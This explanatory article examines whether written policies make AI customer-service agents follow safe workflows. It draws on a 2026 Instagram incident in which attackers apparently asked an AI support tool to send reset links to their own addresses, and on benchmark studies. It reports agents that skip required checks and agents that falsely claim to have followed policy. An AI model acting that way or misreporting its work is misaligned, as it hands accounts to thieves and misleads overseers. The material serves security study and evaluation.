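# Can written policies keep AI customer agents to a safe workflow?

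## What is a workflow rule, and where does an AI customer agent keep it?

An AI customer agent is a language model that talks to a company's customers and can act on their accounts through tools. It can look up an order, change a delivery address, issue a refund or send a password reset link without staff involvement. Software firms such as Salesforce and Intercom sell customer agents that companies adapt to their own business, while other companies build their own using models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

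A workflow rule sets the sequence of steps in a process and what must be true before a given step. Much of customer service has to follow such rules. For example, a shop needs to know who is asking before it discloses an order, and a bank needs a customer's consent before it files a dispute in her name. Companies often state these rules in ordinary language, in a written policy included in the model's instructions. Whether that text can enforce the sequence depends on the agent's other parts and on which part changes an account.

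### The parts of a customer agent

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists a model, tools and instructions as the three components of an agent. An agent that works on customer accounts also involves a conversation, the company's back-end systems and some record of who the customer is.

The model takes in text and produces text. Apart from its training, it can use only what the application sends it: the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The application resends all of this each time it needs a new output.

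The written policy is part of the instructions. OpenAI advises companies to draw it from documents they already have, such as operating procedures and support scripts. Intercom's clients write procedures for its agent, Fin, much as they would for a new colleague, according to Intercom's *Fin Procedures explained*. The arrangement is easiest to see in research benchmarks, because their makers publish the instructions in full. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), which tests customer agents on simulated customers, a few lines tell the model that it is a customer service agent and must always follow the policy, which comes next. Its predecessor, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), includes the complete policy of an imaginary shop. Two of the workflow rules in that policy are that the agent must authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, and that it must list the details of any change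 and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it.

These policies can be long. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built five simulated businesses to test agents on, with policies ranging from 945 words (a retailer) to 3,684 words (a travel company). Each business gives the agent 14 to 28 read tools, which only look up information, and 10 to 16 write tools, which change a record or start a process. The tools connect to between 3 and 18 back-end systems that hold the company's data.

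Systems record who the customer is in very different ways. *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification* (Ozil, 2025) describes a Salesforce product whose software keeps this record in two variables outside the conversation. "Verified" holds whether the customer has passed a check, and "Verified Customer Id" holds which customer it is. In the τ-bench shop, the agent looks up a user ID, and the only record of the lookup is a line in the conversation.

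### From a sentence to a changed database

Suppose a customer of the τ-bench shop asks to exchange a T-shirt that is too small for a larger one. The application sends the model her message, the policy and a description of each tool. Once the agent has found the order and the customer has agreed to the details, the model outputs a tool call containing the name of the exchange function, the order number, the old and new items, and a payment method. The tool call alone doesn't change the shop's records. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model then produces either another tool call or a reply to the customer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process for OpenAI's models.

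*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits this cycle into four steps. The model generates text (infer), the software extracts a tool call from it (invoke), the tool runs (execute), and the result goes back into the model's input (feedback). Only the execute step changes the data behind the tools. A forbidden change to an account therefore always passes through ordinary software before it reaches the database, even when it originated in the model's output.

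Whoever writes that software decides what it checks. The exchange function in τ-bench checks that the order exists and has the status "delivered", that the items belong to it, that the replacement is in stock and of the same product type, and that the payment method is in the order owner's profile. If a gift card is to cover a price difference, the function also checks the card's balance. It then sets the order's status to "exchange requested". It does not check whether the customer said yes, or whether the person in the conversation owns the order. The tool's description does say that the customer must say yes, but that description is text for the model to read, and removing it would not change how the function runs.

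### Authentication, authorisation and account recovery

Authentication establishes that a person who claims to be a certain customer is that customer. NIST, the US standards agency, sets requirements for government systems in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which treat authentication as showing that a claimant is a subscriber the system has authenticated before. An email address typed into a chat identifies an account but doesn't show that the owner typed it, since many other people may know the address. The τ-bench policy still accepts an email address, or a name and postcode, as authentication, which is tolerable in a benchmark because the customers are imaginary.

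*Import the Agent and Add Customer Verification*, a Salesforce lesson for developers, shows the difference. The first working version of its agent asks for an email address and then displays that customer's support cases to whoever supplied it. The rest of the lesson fixes this. The agent sends a code to the address on file, the customer types the code into the chat, and a separate action checks it against the code that was sent.

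Authorisation determines what an authenticated person may do. A customer who has proved her identity may see only her own orders, so the τ-bench policy requires the agent to refuse any request that concerns another user. In Ozil's example, a resort's booking action takes the customer's ID from the "Verified Customer Id" variable instead of having the model fill it in, so the agent can book only for the person who passed the identity check.

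Account recovery is for people who cannot authenticate. Users forget passwords, break or sell the phone that holds their credentials, and lose access to the mailbox an account depends on, according to an article by IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals. NIST recognises four general recovery methods: a recovery code the subscriber saved earlier, a code the provider sends to a recovery address, a code it sends to a trusted associate, and a repeat of the original identity check. NIST also allows a provider to add its own method, such as an interaction with one of its agents, but the provider must base the method on a risk analysis and document it.

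Account recovery gives control of an account to someone who has just failed to prove ownership in the normal way, so its safety depends heavily on the recovery address. The NIST guidelines require a provider that adds a new recovery address to send a confirmation code to it, and the address is established only once the subscriber returns the correct code. Many sites do something similar at sign-up. Reddit, in an example from IDPro, had new users click a one-time link before it treated their email addresses as valid. NIST also requires the provider to notify the subscriber of every recovery. If the only electronic address on file is the one that received the recovery code, the provider must also send a notice to a postal address, so that a thief who controls the mailbox isn't the only person notified.

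A returned code proves that somebody reads mail at the new address, but not that this person owns the account. NIST's wording addresses this by specifying that the subscriber, its term for the account holder, returns the code. The provider still has to know that it is dealing with the subscriber.

### States, traces and invariants

Engineers describe processes like these as state machines, which are sets of states and the permitted moves between them. Orders in the τ-bench shop follow a simple one. The agent can cancel or modify a pending order, but once it has modified the items, it can't modify the order again or cancel it. A delivered order can move to "return requested" or "exchange requested". No move leads from "delivered" to "cancelled", so the agent can't cancel a delivered order, however politely or urgently the customer asks.

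A trace is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. Kamath and colleagues leave out the messages and define each event as a tuple (*P*, *x*, *σ*, *T*), where *P* is the tool, *x* the input, *σ* the relevant facts about the stored data just before the call, and *T* the output. The facts in *σ* matter because some of them, such as who owns an order, may be recorded only in the database and not appear in the history of calls.

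A workflow invariant is a condition that must hold in every run of a process, whatever the customer says. Kamath and colleagues formalise one for the τ-bench shop. Before the agent calls the tool that returns order details, it must have successfully called the tool that finds a user by email address. The order must also exist and belong to the user that call found. Without the ownership condition, a customer could authenticate as herself and then read a stranger's order, even if the agent followed the prescribed sequence. Rules about the order of steps nearly always need to specify whose account the steps apply to as well.

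Rules also combine. The *AgentOrca* benchmark (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects 92 constraints from five domains, including banking and health care, and sorts their combinations into four types. An action may depend on a single condition, on several at once, on any one of several, or on a chain that the agent must verify in a fixed order. For example, before renewing a vehicle's insurance, the agent must verify first that the user has a registered vehicle and then that the vehicle is currently insured. Each constraint appears both as a sentence in the agent's instructions and as code that supplies the correct answer for grading.

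### The reset link

The running example is this invariant: *a password reset link may go only to an address already established as the account owner's.* As in the NIST guidelines, an address is "established" once the account holder has returned a code sent to it. Here are two runs of an imaginary customer agent, with the messages summarized.

| Step | A run that keeps the rule | A run that breaks the rule |
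|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person reports a forgotten password and names an account. | A person reports a lost mailbox, names an account and gives a new email address. |
| 2 | The agent looks up the account. | The agent looks up the account. |
| 3 | The agent requests a reset link for the account. | The agent changes the email address on the account. |
| 4 | The link goes to the address the owner established long ago. | The agent requests a reset link for the account. |
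| 5 | The owner opens the link and sets a new password. | The link goes to the new address, and whoever reads mail there sets a new password. |

In the first run, the agent never finds out who is typing. It doesn't need to, because the link goes to the owner's mailbox, so an impostor who starts the same conversation gains nothing.

Every step of the second run looks acceptable on its own. Customers do lose access to their mailboxes, and support desks routinely update contact addresses and send reset links to the address on file. The request for the link is the same tool call with the same arguments in both runs, so a reviewer who saw only that call could not tell them apart. The fault is that the agent changed the address without authenticating the person asking, then used that address for the reset as if the account owner had provided it. Sending a confirmation code to the new address would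 not have helped if that person was a thief, who could read the code and return it.

The final state of the data may not reveal the fault either. An honest customer's account can also have a new email address and a new password after a proper recovery. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel from banking. Two agents file disputes over an unauthorised transaction, and the disputes match in every field. But only one agent tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it, as a US regulation requires in that case. The other agent's omission shows only in the traces.

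Security researchers have names for deliberately exploiting such gaps. A state-machine attack gets a system to accept a step that its current state should forbid. A protocol attack uses individually valid messages in an order or combination that defeats the purpose of the exchange. If a thief started the second run in the table, it would be an example of both.

### Places to put the rule

The most direct place for the reset rule is the written policy, in a sentence that forbids the agent to send a link to an address the owner has not established. Many of the rules in τ-bench exist only in this form. Its airline policy states that the booking system does not check certain conditions for changes and cancellations, so the agent must make sure they apply before it calls the tool.

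A company can also give the rule to a second model that reviews the first one's work. OpenAI's guide describes models that classify incoming messages as off-topic or unsafe, and recommends combining them with authentication, authorisation and access controls. Kamath and colleagues describe DynaGuard, a separate model that evaluates the agent's output against policies the company supplies.

A workflow rule can also be kept in the code around the tools, which runs between the model's request and its execution. Ozil's resort groups its actions into two sets, and a filter on the "Verified" variable blocks bookings for anyone who has not passed the check. In CXBench's default mode, the agent can only prepare a draft. The surrounding software submits the draft only after the customer has confirmed the required fields, and only if it matches what she confirmed. Intercom's clients can add conditions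 and code to a procedure otherwise written in prose.

Finally, the rule can be kept in the back end. The system that issues reset links could look up when and how the account's address was established, and refuse to send a link if the address doesn't satisfy the rule. This check would apply to every route into the account, including the website and the screens that human staff use. In τ-bench, the tool and the back end's interface are the same function, so the refusal to exchange an undelivered order counts as both a tool check and a back-end check.

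Real products mix these. In the Salesforce lesson, a numbered list in plain English guides the agent through verification. A variable called "IsVerifiedCustomer" starts as false, and the action that compares the codes sets its new value. An if/else condition in the code then checks the variable. If it is true, the model receives a written instruction to run the action that fetches the customer's cases. If it is false, the conversation moves to verification.

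## What has gone wrong when support agents could change accounts?

In spring 2026, an Instagram support tool sent password reset links for thousands of accounts to people who did not own those accounts. This broke the rule in the running example, which allows a reset link to go only to an address already established as the account owner's. Meta, which owns Instagram, described the incident to state attorneys general, the attackers posted videos online, and reporters saw some of Meta's internal documents. These sources describe the same outcome but differ on which step failed, which affects how much the case can teach us about written policies.

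### The recovery tool

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. The assistant could reset passwords and do other account maintenance, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first press report of the attacks. Meta presented it partly as a defence against account theft that was supposed to notice suspicious changes of location or password, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*. In a launch statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*, Meta said it was "rigorously testing each of these AI systems".

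Meta had good reason to automate account recovery. Under the older process, recovering a locked account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to The CyberSec Guru, a blog quoted by the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Meta says its agents increased the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% last year, according to the New York Times article *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026).

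### What Meta told the attorneys general

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, describes High Touch Support as "AI-assisted" help for people who cannot get into their Instagram accounts. Users of the tool can ask for a password reset link to be emailed to them. The system should have rejected the request if the address the person supplied differed from the one on the account. Because of a bug in what Meta calls "a separate code path", it sent the link to the supplied address anyway. Whoever received the link could set a new password, and could then log in if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication.

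An intruder could have seen the owner's email address, phone number, date of birth, private messages and linked accounts. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had looked at.

The letter covers only Nebraska's 37 users. The total of 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, comes from Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Meta included a Nebraska user if someone had reset the password through the tool, the account had no two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person had probably logged in. It called the 37 an upper bound because some of the resets may have been by the real owners recovering their accounts. SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the total, but this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gives it as "at least 20,225", which presents an upper bound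 as a minimum.

Even with all its own records, Meta could not fully distinguish thieves from account owners, because both had reset a password and then logged in.

Five days after the letter, Isaac and Tan published larger figures from internal Meta documents. The attacks affected roughly 34,000 accounts. The attackers breached about 20,000 of these and changed the user names of more than 3,500. Isaac and Tan do not explain what protected the other 14,000. Two-factor authentication may have protected some, since an attacker could reset the password and still fail to log in.

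The attackers were largely after short user names, and claimed to have taken names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Others wanted an audience, and posted pro-Iranian messages on the account of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Press reports usually list the Obama White House account first among the victims. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta confirmed the hack of that account but disputed that it was done this way.

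### Six weeks before discovery

Meta's entry in the Maine listing dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The flaw may be older. The Decoder, citing The CyberSec Guru, reports that the method was first mentioned on the messaging service Telegram in late March, the month the assistant launched. Neither the letter nor the listing breaks the total down by day, so it is unclear how many thefts happened before instructions began to spread widely on Telegram at the end of May.

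The discovery date is also uncertain. The Decoder reports that Meta shipped an emergency fix on the evening of Friday 29 May, two days before the company says it discovered the attacks. In the letter, Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks, which took the faulty code path out of service, and cancelled every outstanding reset link the path had produced. It then required a security check on all potentially affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords.

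Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported that more users said the next day that they had lost their accounts, and that members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. This is weak evidence that the fix had failed, because owners may notice a theft days after it happens, and people who sell stolen accounts benefit if others believe the sellers can get more. The CyberSec Guru also claimed that a different weakness, in Facebook's recovery process, was still open. Meta has promised to review similar recovery processes on all its platforms.

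The internal documents describe a narrower response than the letter might suggest. According to Isaac and Tan, Meta's staff agreed to leave all products running and pause one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat". Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) treats this experiment as the tool the attackers used. If so, both descriptions can be true, because Meta could switch off that tool and keep the rest of its AI support.

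### Two accounts of the same theft

Press accounts differed from Meta's. According to 404 Media, hackers said they had asked the assistant to change the email address on the target account, and it had done so. KrebsOnSecurity describes a video in which the assistant accepts a new address for an account, sends a one-time code there, and then allows a password reset. *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account*, published by eWeek, reports that TechCrunch confirmed the inbox in the video had received the code. Returning the code showed only that the person asking could read mail at the new address.

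| | Meta's account | The press account |
|---|---|---|
| What the person requested | A reset link, sent to an address the person supplied | A new email address on the account, followed by a password reset |
| What the system failed to check | Whether the supplied address matched the one on the account | Whether the person owned the account |
| The address on the account | Need not have changed | Changed before the reset |
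| Effect of comparing addresses just before the reset | The system refuses to send the link | The system sends the link, because the new address is now on the account |

The last row affects whether Meta's repair is enough. Meta says that before relaunching the tool, it will make sure the system verifies an email address "against existing account information" before starting any reset. That would be enough if the fault was the one described in Meta's letter. But if the assistant had added the new address to the account, the thief's address would match and the reset would go ahead. The system would also need to block the change of address or check how each address was added. This is why the rule in the running example refers to an address "already established as the account owner's" rather than the address on file.

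Both descriptions could fit the same events. The video shows a request to link an address and the assistant going along with it. The software may have stored that address on the account, or may have used it once as the destination for a code and a link. The screen would look much the same either way. TechCrunch's test confirms that a code reached an outside inbox, but not whether the account's record had changed by then.

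### Did the model fail, or the code?

Meta says the code failed. "The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended," its lawyer wrote in the letter. Stone told the New York Times that some back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. Android Authority agrees and blames the verification around the chatbot.

Meta has an interest in this version because a fault in one code path is much less damaging to its new "business agent" than a model that gives away accounts. It had introduced that product, which other companies can use to serve their customers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, in the week before the New York Times article. Still, the assistant's harshest critics also describe a fault in the code. The CyberSec Guru calls the case a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that has more privileges than its user and can be led into using them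 on the user's behalf. The remedy in The Decoder's article is a fixed check before any password reset, such as a confirmation sent to the original email address or to a device the owner has already verified. According to the article, the interface the assistant could call lacked that check.

The same article also describes the attack as a prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats outside text as instructions to follow. This description fits less well, because a recovery assistant is meant to handle requests for help with an email address or a password. The published accounts describe a plain request, with little sign that anyone had to persuade the model to break a rule. The request was harmful because it came from the wrong person, and its wording could not show that.

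A check in the code was almost certainly missing, because in thousands of cases the software that issues reset links sent one to a stranger. We don't know whether a written rule failed as well. Meta may have instructed the model to confirm ownership before doing anything to an account, in which case the model broke the policy and the code did not stop it. The instructions may have had no such rule, in which case the model correctly followed a defective policy. Or Meta may have told the model that the software would check the address, in which case the model relied on a check that did not work. All three would have produced the same emails, and Meta's phrase "functioned as intended" fits at least the last two.

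To decide between them, an outsider would need the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the traces of some affected conversations, none of which Meta has published. The traces would show whether the model called a tool that changes an account's address or only passed an address along with a request for a link. They would also show whether the model ever refused such a request, and what the person did next. The Instagram case is therefore good evidence of what happens when the code lacks a check, but very limited evidence of how well a model follows a written rule.

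Meta promised to repair the check "in the Instagram recovery entry point", and the internal documents refer to "all other entrypoints" that would stay available. This suggests that Instagram had several routes into account recovery and did at least some of the checking separately on each, although Meta has not described the design in enough detail to confirm it. A single check in the system that issues the links would have covered every route.

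### Two-factor authentication

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a texted code or a passkey. Meta told Nebraska that a thief with a new password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the hackers who released the video also said their method worked only on accounts without it. The site concluded that even a texted code, the weakest option Instagram offers, would probably have stopped them.

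Other outlets reported the opposite. The Decoder wrote that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication completely, and Quartz (2026) wrote that they did this by having the chatbot change the email address. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that the new address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication. The Next Web wrote that two-factor authentication may have blocked some takeovers.

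The first version has better support because Meta and the hackers agreed on this point despite having opposite interests, and hackers advertising an attack have no obvious reason to invent a limit to it. The other outlets may have mistaken the one-time code sent to the new address for the account's second factor. That code confirms an email address during recovery, whereas a second factor protects the login that follows.

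The disagreement also affects the count of victims, because Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication. If attackers did get past that protection on some accounts, the 20,225 figure leaves out those victims and is not an upper bound.

If Meta and the hackers are right, one safeguard, the second-factor check at login, held throughout the six weeks. It applied regardless of what anyone had told the assistant or whether the password was new. But it protected only the owners who had turned it on, and even for them the recovery process had already broken its own rule by sending the link.

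### Would human staff have done better?

According to The Next Web, a person on a help desk would have checked who was asking before touching the account. It offers no evidence about how often human staff do this, and its list of older ways to steal accounts gives reason for doubt. In one of them, a thief bribes a phone company employee to make a forbidden change, moving the victim's number to the thief's SIM card.

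Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told KrebsOnSecurity that people can talk human support staff into giving them access to someone else's account, and that AI chatbots are just as eager to help and just as easy to trick. If he is right, a company that moves its written procedure from a help desk to a model is still open to the same trickery.

Automation can increase the scale of the problem, though. Android Authority points out that a representative who approves one fraudulent recovery makes one mistake, whereas an automated process can repeat the mistake around the clock for anyone who learns how to trigger it. Human staff also vary, so a thief who fools one employee may reach a more careful one on the next call, and some employees will mention an odd request to a colleague. Software with a missing check gives every caller the same result. The fault is therefore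 easy to exploit in bulk, but Meta could also close the whole route in a day once it knew.

This evidence doesn't show whether the assistant was safer than the process it replaced. Meta reports a 30% rise in recovered accounts, which helped people who had lost theirs, but that figure covers the year before the attacks. Meta did not give the New York Times a comparable figure for accounts that its agents or its human staff had handed to the wrong person.

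### From incidents to rates

Other services besides Instagram have had such weaknesses. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes flaws in several companies' customer agents, some of which disclosed data or acted on an account for someone other than its owner. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire report that this research earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends from companies that pay outsiders to find security faults.

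Reports like these show that a failure is possible in a working product, and sometimes which check was missing. A company cannot learn from them how often its own agent would break a rule. For the reset rule, that rate would be the number of links sent to addresses the owner had not established, divided by the number of times somebody asked for such a link.

Meta has published neither number. The 20,225 may include owners who recovered their own accounts. It excludes every account where two-factor authentication stopped the thief at login, even though sending the reset link broke the rule there too. The 34,000 in the internal documents may be closer to the number of wrongly sent links, but Isaac and Tan do not define it that precisely. There are no public figures for how many people used the tool properly in those weeks or how many improper requests it refused.

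Official notices are a poor source of such figures. Maine's listing has fields for the number of people affected, the dates and the type of breach, which Meta's entry gives only as "Other". The listing has no field for the cause or for the number of requests the system handled correctly.

The incidents that reach the public are also an unusual sample. The Instagram attackers took over famous accounts and posted videos of their method, and by Meta's dates the thefts had gone on for more than six weeks before the company discovered them. A thief who quietly took a few obscure accounts through another company's agent might never be reported. Conversations in which an agent broke its procedure with an honest customer also go unreported, because the right person got the account back and had nothing to complain about. To count those failures, testers need experiments in which they know beforehand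 what the agent should do and can read every trace.

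## How reliably do agents follow a written procedure?

Researchers measure how often agents break their procedures by having the agents serve invented customers in small simulated businesses. In CXBench, agents got the right result in 69% of runs, but they both got the right result and followed the whole procedure in only 14%.

### Simulated customers and working tools

In each run, a second language model plays the customer and replies to the agent's messages. It works from a private script that gives the customer's name, order and goal. The agent has the company's written policy and tools that change a small database of invented records. When the conversation ends, a grader decides whether the agent passed.

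τ-bench applied this design to an airline and a shop. Its successor, τ²-Bench, added a phone company, where the customer has tools too and the agent must talk her through steps it cannot take itself. The standard set has 50 tasks for the airline and 114 for each of the other two businesses. In some tasks the agent should make a change, and in others it should refuse one that the policy forbids.

Both benchmarks grade mainly by the final state of the database. Task designers write a correct sequence of tool calls, which determines how the database should look at the end, and an agent passes if its own run ends in an equivalent state, by whatever route (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026, *A Matter of TASTE*). This makes grading quick and objective, and it doesn't penalise an unexpected but sensible route. However, a skipped step goes unnoticed if the final data are correct. τ-bench can also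 check single actions and messages, but for most tasks those checks don't count towards the main score.

Other graders examine the trace. Ordinary software can check whether one tool call came before another, or whether the agent submitted the same details that the customer confirmed. It can't easily check whether a message explained a customer's rights properly, so some experiments use another language model with a checklist to judge this. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the agent's traces against them.

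### Success in every try

An agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, because neither the agent's text nor the simulated customer's is the same in every run. τ-bench therefore reports a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent passes the same task in all of *k* tries. If the agent passed *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

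where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. The benchmark then averages this over all tasks. For example, an agent that passed three runs out of four has a pass^2 of 3/6, or one half, because three of the six possible pairs of runs contain no failure. With four runs and *k* = 4, the measure is simply the share of tasks that the agent passed every time.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports an unguarded baseline in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried each of 50 airline tasks four times. The agent passed 64% of all tries, and it passed all four tries on 23 tasks, or 46%. If every try had the same independent 64% chance of success, we would expect it to pass all four on about 17% of tasks (0.64⁴). On the other 27 tasks, it passed 36 of 108 tries, or one in three.

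So the failures cluster in particular tasks. A company that tests its agent can find these tasks and work on them. But the average failure rate is a poor guide to what a given customer will experience. Someone who requests one of these tasks can expect trouble each time she asks, and a thief who finds a request that the agent mishandles can use it repeatedly.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency separately from success. They ran 15 models five times each on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, with the setting that controls randomness at zero wherever the model supported this. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent passes a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This is 1 for an agent that always passes or always fails, and 0 for one that passes half the time. An agent that passes four runs out of five scores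 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic in the study.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that the agents chose much the same kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. This is often harmless, as when an agent checks the stock before looking up a delivery address instead of after, but it matters a great deal when the agent does the identity check. Some models also succeeded less often when the researchers rephrased a request without changing its meaning.

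### Failed tasks and broken rules

An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule, for example by giving a tool the wrong flight number or never making a tool call that the customer needed. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) estimate that policy violations account for only about a quarter of the failed runs on τ²-Bench's airline tasks.

GPT-5.4's results fit that estimate. It failed 72 of its 200 airline runs, but only 13 of those failures came from the 24 tasks in which it should have prevented a forbidden change. The other 59 came from the 26 tasks in which it should have made a permitted change. Some of these 59 may also have involved a broken rule, but the agent mostly had trouble giving customers what they were entitled to.

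The benchmark can also be wrong. According to Rabanser and colleagues, an earlier review found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous request. They therefore used only the other 26. Rabinovich and colleagues used a corrected version, while Kang and colleagues used the standard tasks. A correct agent fails a task with a wrong answer key every time, so wrong keys may have produced some of the clustering in GPT-5.4's results.

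Another reason not to read these scores as a measure of how well agents follow workflow rules is that two of the three written policies contain few such rules. Kang and colleagues classified the policies' requirements and found that those about the order of steps made up 54% of the phone company's policy, but only 4.7% of the airline's and 3.6% of the shop's. An agent could do very well on the airline tasks without showing much about whether it keeps steps in order.

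### The same constraint as text and as code

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the later version of AgentOrca, tests more directly whether agents follow a procedure. It states its constraints in both text and code. The code version lets the researchers produce many test cases with known answers by switching single conditions on and off.

In one case from the first version, the agent may book a driving test only if the customer is old enough, is eligible for the test and has asked for a valid time slot. The agent should book if all three conditions hold, and refuse if the researchers change one so that it fails. A run in that version passes only if the agent takes no action that the code would have blocked, its database matches the one the code produces, and it makes every required check before the action that the check protects, so an agent that guesses correctly without checking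 still fails.

In the first version, from March 2025, GPT-4o passed 69% of 663 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49%. Those results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2024. The June 2025 version tests 18 models on more than 900 cases, with 167 tools across seven customer service domains. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did better than the rest. OpenAI's o4-mini-high was among the best, while other powerful models passed between 30% and 50% of cases.

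Current models would probably score higher on SOPBench, but its design is still useful. The code version passes every case because it is also the answer key, so any shortfall comes from leaving the rule to the model. For the same reason, SOPBench can't measure how often a company's programmers would encode a rule wrongly, as Meta's apparently did.

### Right results without the required checks

An agent can also pass a task despite breaking a rule. Rabinovich and colleagues call this a near miss when the agent skipped a check and happened to be right. In their example, an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. A customer gives her reservation number, says she booked that morning and asks to cancel. The agent cancels without opening the reservation to check the date. She was telling the truth, so the final state of the database is correct.

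To find such runs, Rabinovich and colleagues used code that an existing system, ToolGuard, generates from a written policy. The code checks a planned change against the rules, which for a cancellation requires fetching the booking date. They replayed this code for each change an agent had made. For each piece of information the code needed, they searched the earlier part of the trace for a tool call that would have supplied it. If they found none, the agent had acted without knowing whether the rule allowed the change.

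The study tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and a chat version of GPT-5, with 200 runs each. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of successful runs in which the agent changed a record contained a near miss.

The true share of skipped or useless checks may be higher, because the method measures only whether the agent had fetched the information, not whether it acted on it. It also leaves out rules about what the agent must tell the customer and when it must ask for consent. Panavas and colleagues (2026) saw agents perform a required check and then ignore the result, according to Notes by Lex's *llm agents do not reliably follow company policies*. Their agents also often reported following the policy when they had broken it, so a company can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

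Near misses are harmless only while customers are honest. An agent that takes a customer's word for a booking date will get most honest customers' cancellations right. An agent that takes a customer's word for who she is will do just as well on a test in which every simulated customer owns the account she asks about, but by following the same steps it will give a thief access to someone else's account.

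Kang and colleagues focused on the order of steps. For each of 40 phone company tasks, two of them independently listed the required steps in order, such as identification first and diagnosis before any repair, then compared lists and agreed on a final version. Unguarded GPT-5.4 got both the result and the order right in 17.5% of 160 runs. Of the runs with the right result, only about 35% had every step in place.

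### CXBench and the false-pass

Yu and colleagues built CXBench, published in October 2026, to grade an agent's result and process separately. It has 20 tasks in each of six fields: banking, telecommunications, insurance, health care, utilities and government benefits. They extracted 53 requirements from public regulations and tied each to the evidence that should appear in the trace. Software checks 53 rules, such as those on the order of steps and the agent's permissions. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks the rest against a list for each task.

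Seven models each attempted 120 tasks once, for a total of 840 runs. Of these, 582 (69.3%) reached the right outcome, but only 116 (13.8%) also followed the required process. The other 466 runs with the right outcome broke the process and are called false-passes. They make up about four in five of the runs that a test of outcomes alone would have accepted.

| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and process | False-pass |
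|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 60.0% |
| All seven | 69.3% | 13.8% | 55.5% |

GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash tied on outcomes, but GLM-5.1 followed the full process more often. With 120 tasks and one run each, such differences are uncertain. Only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons between models were statistically significant.

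Results varied more by field than by model. In banking, agents got the right outcome (filing the correct dispute) in 94.3% of runs, but they did everything correctly in only 5.7% because they nearly always left something out. In health care, they got the outcome right in only 13.6% of runs. Agents did everything correctly most often in telecommunications and utilities, at 26.4% of runs in each.

One of the false passes resembles the account recovery problem. An insurance customer wanted a review of a possible total loss. The agent, GPT-5.4 mini, prepared the request, the customer confirmed it, and the software submitted exactly what she had confirmed. But the agent never checked whether the person reporting the loss was authorized to report it.

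These rates depend on how strict the grader is. A single failed item, however minor, fails the whole run. Some items come from a company's workflow and not from the law. One such rule requires the agent to read an insurance policy summary before it checks the reporter's authority, and agents broke it in 47 of the false-passes. The agents also saw only their own instructions and not the complete grading specification, so some may have failed on points that the checklist stated more exactly than the instructions did. A false-pass in CXBench means the agent broke the benchmark's rules, but a lawyer would have to decide whether it also broke the law.

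### How far to trust the judge

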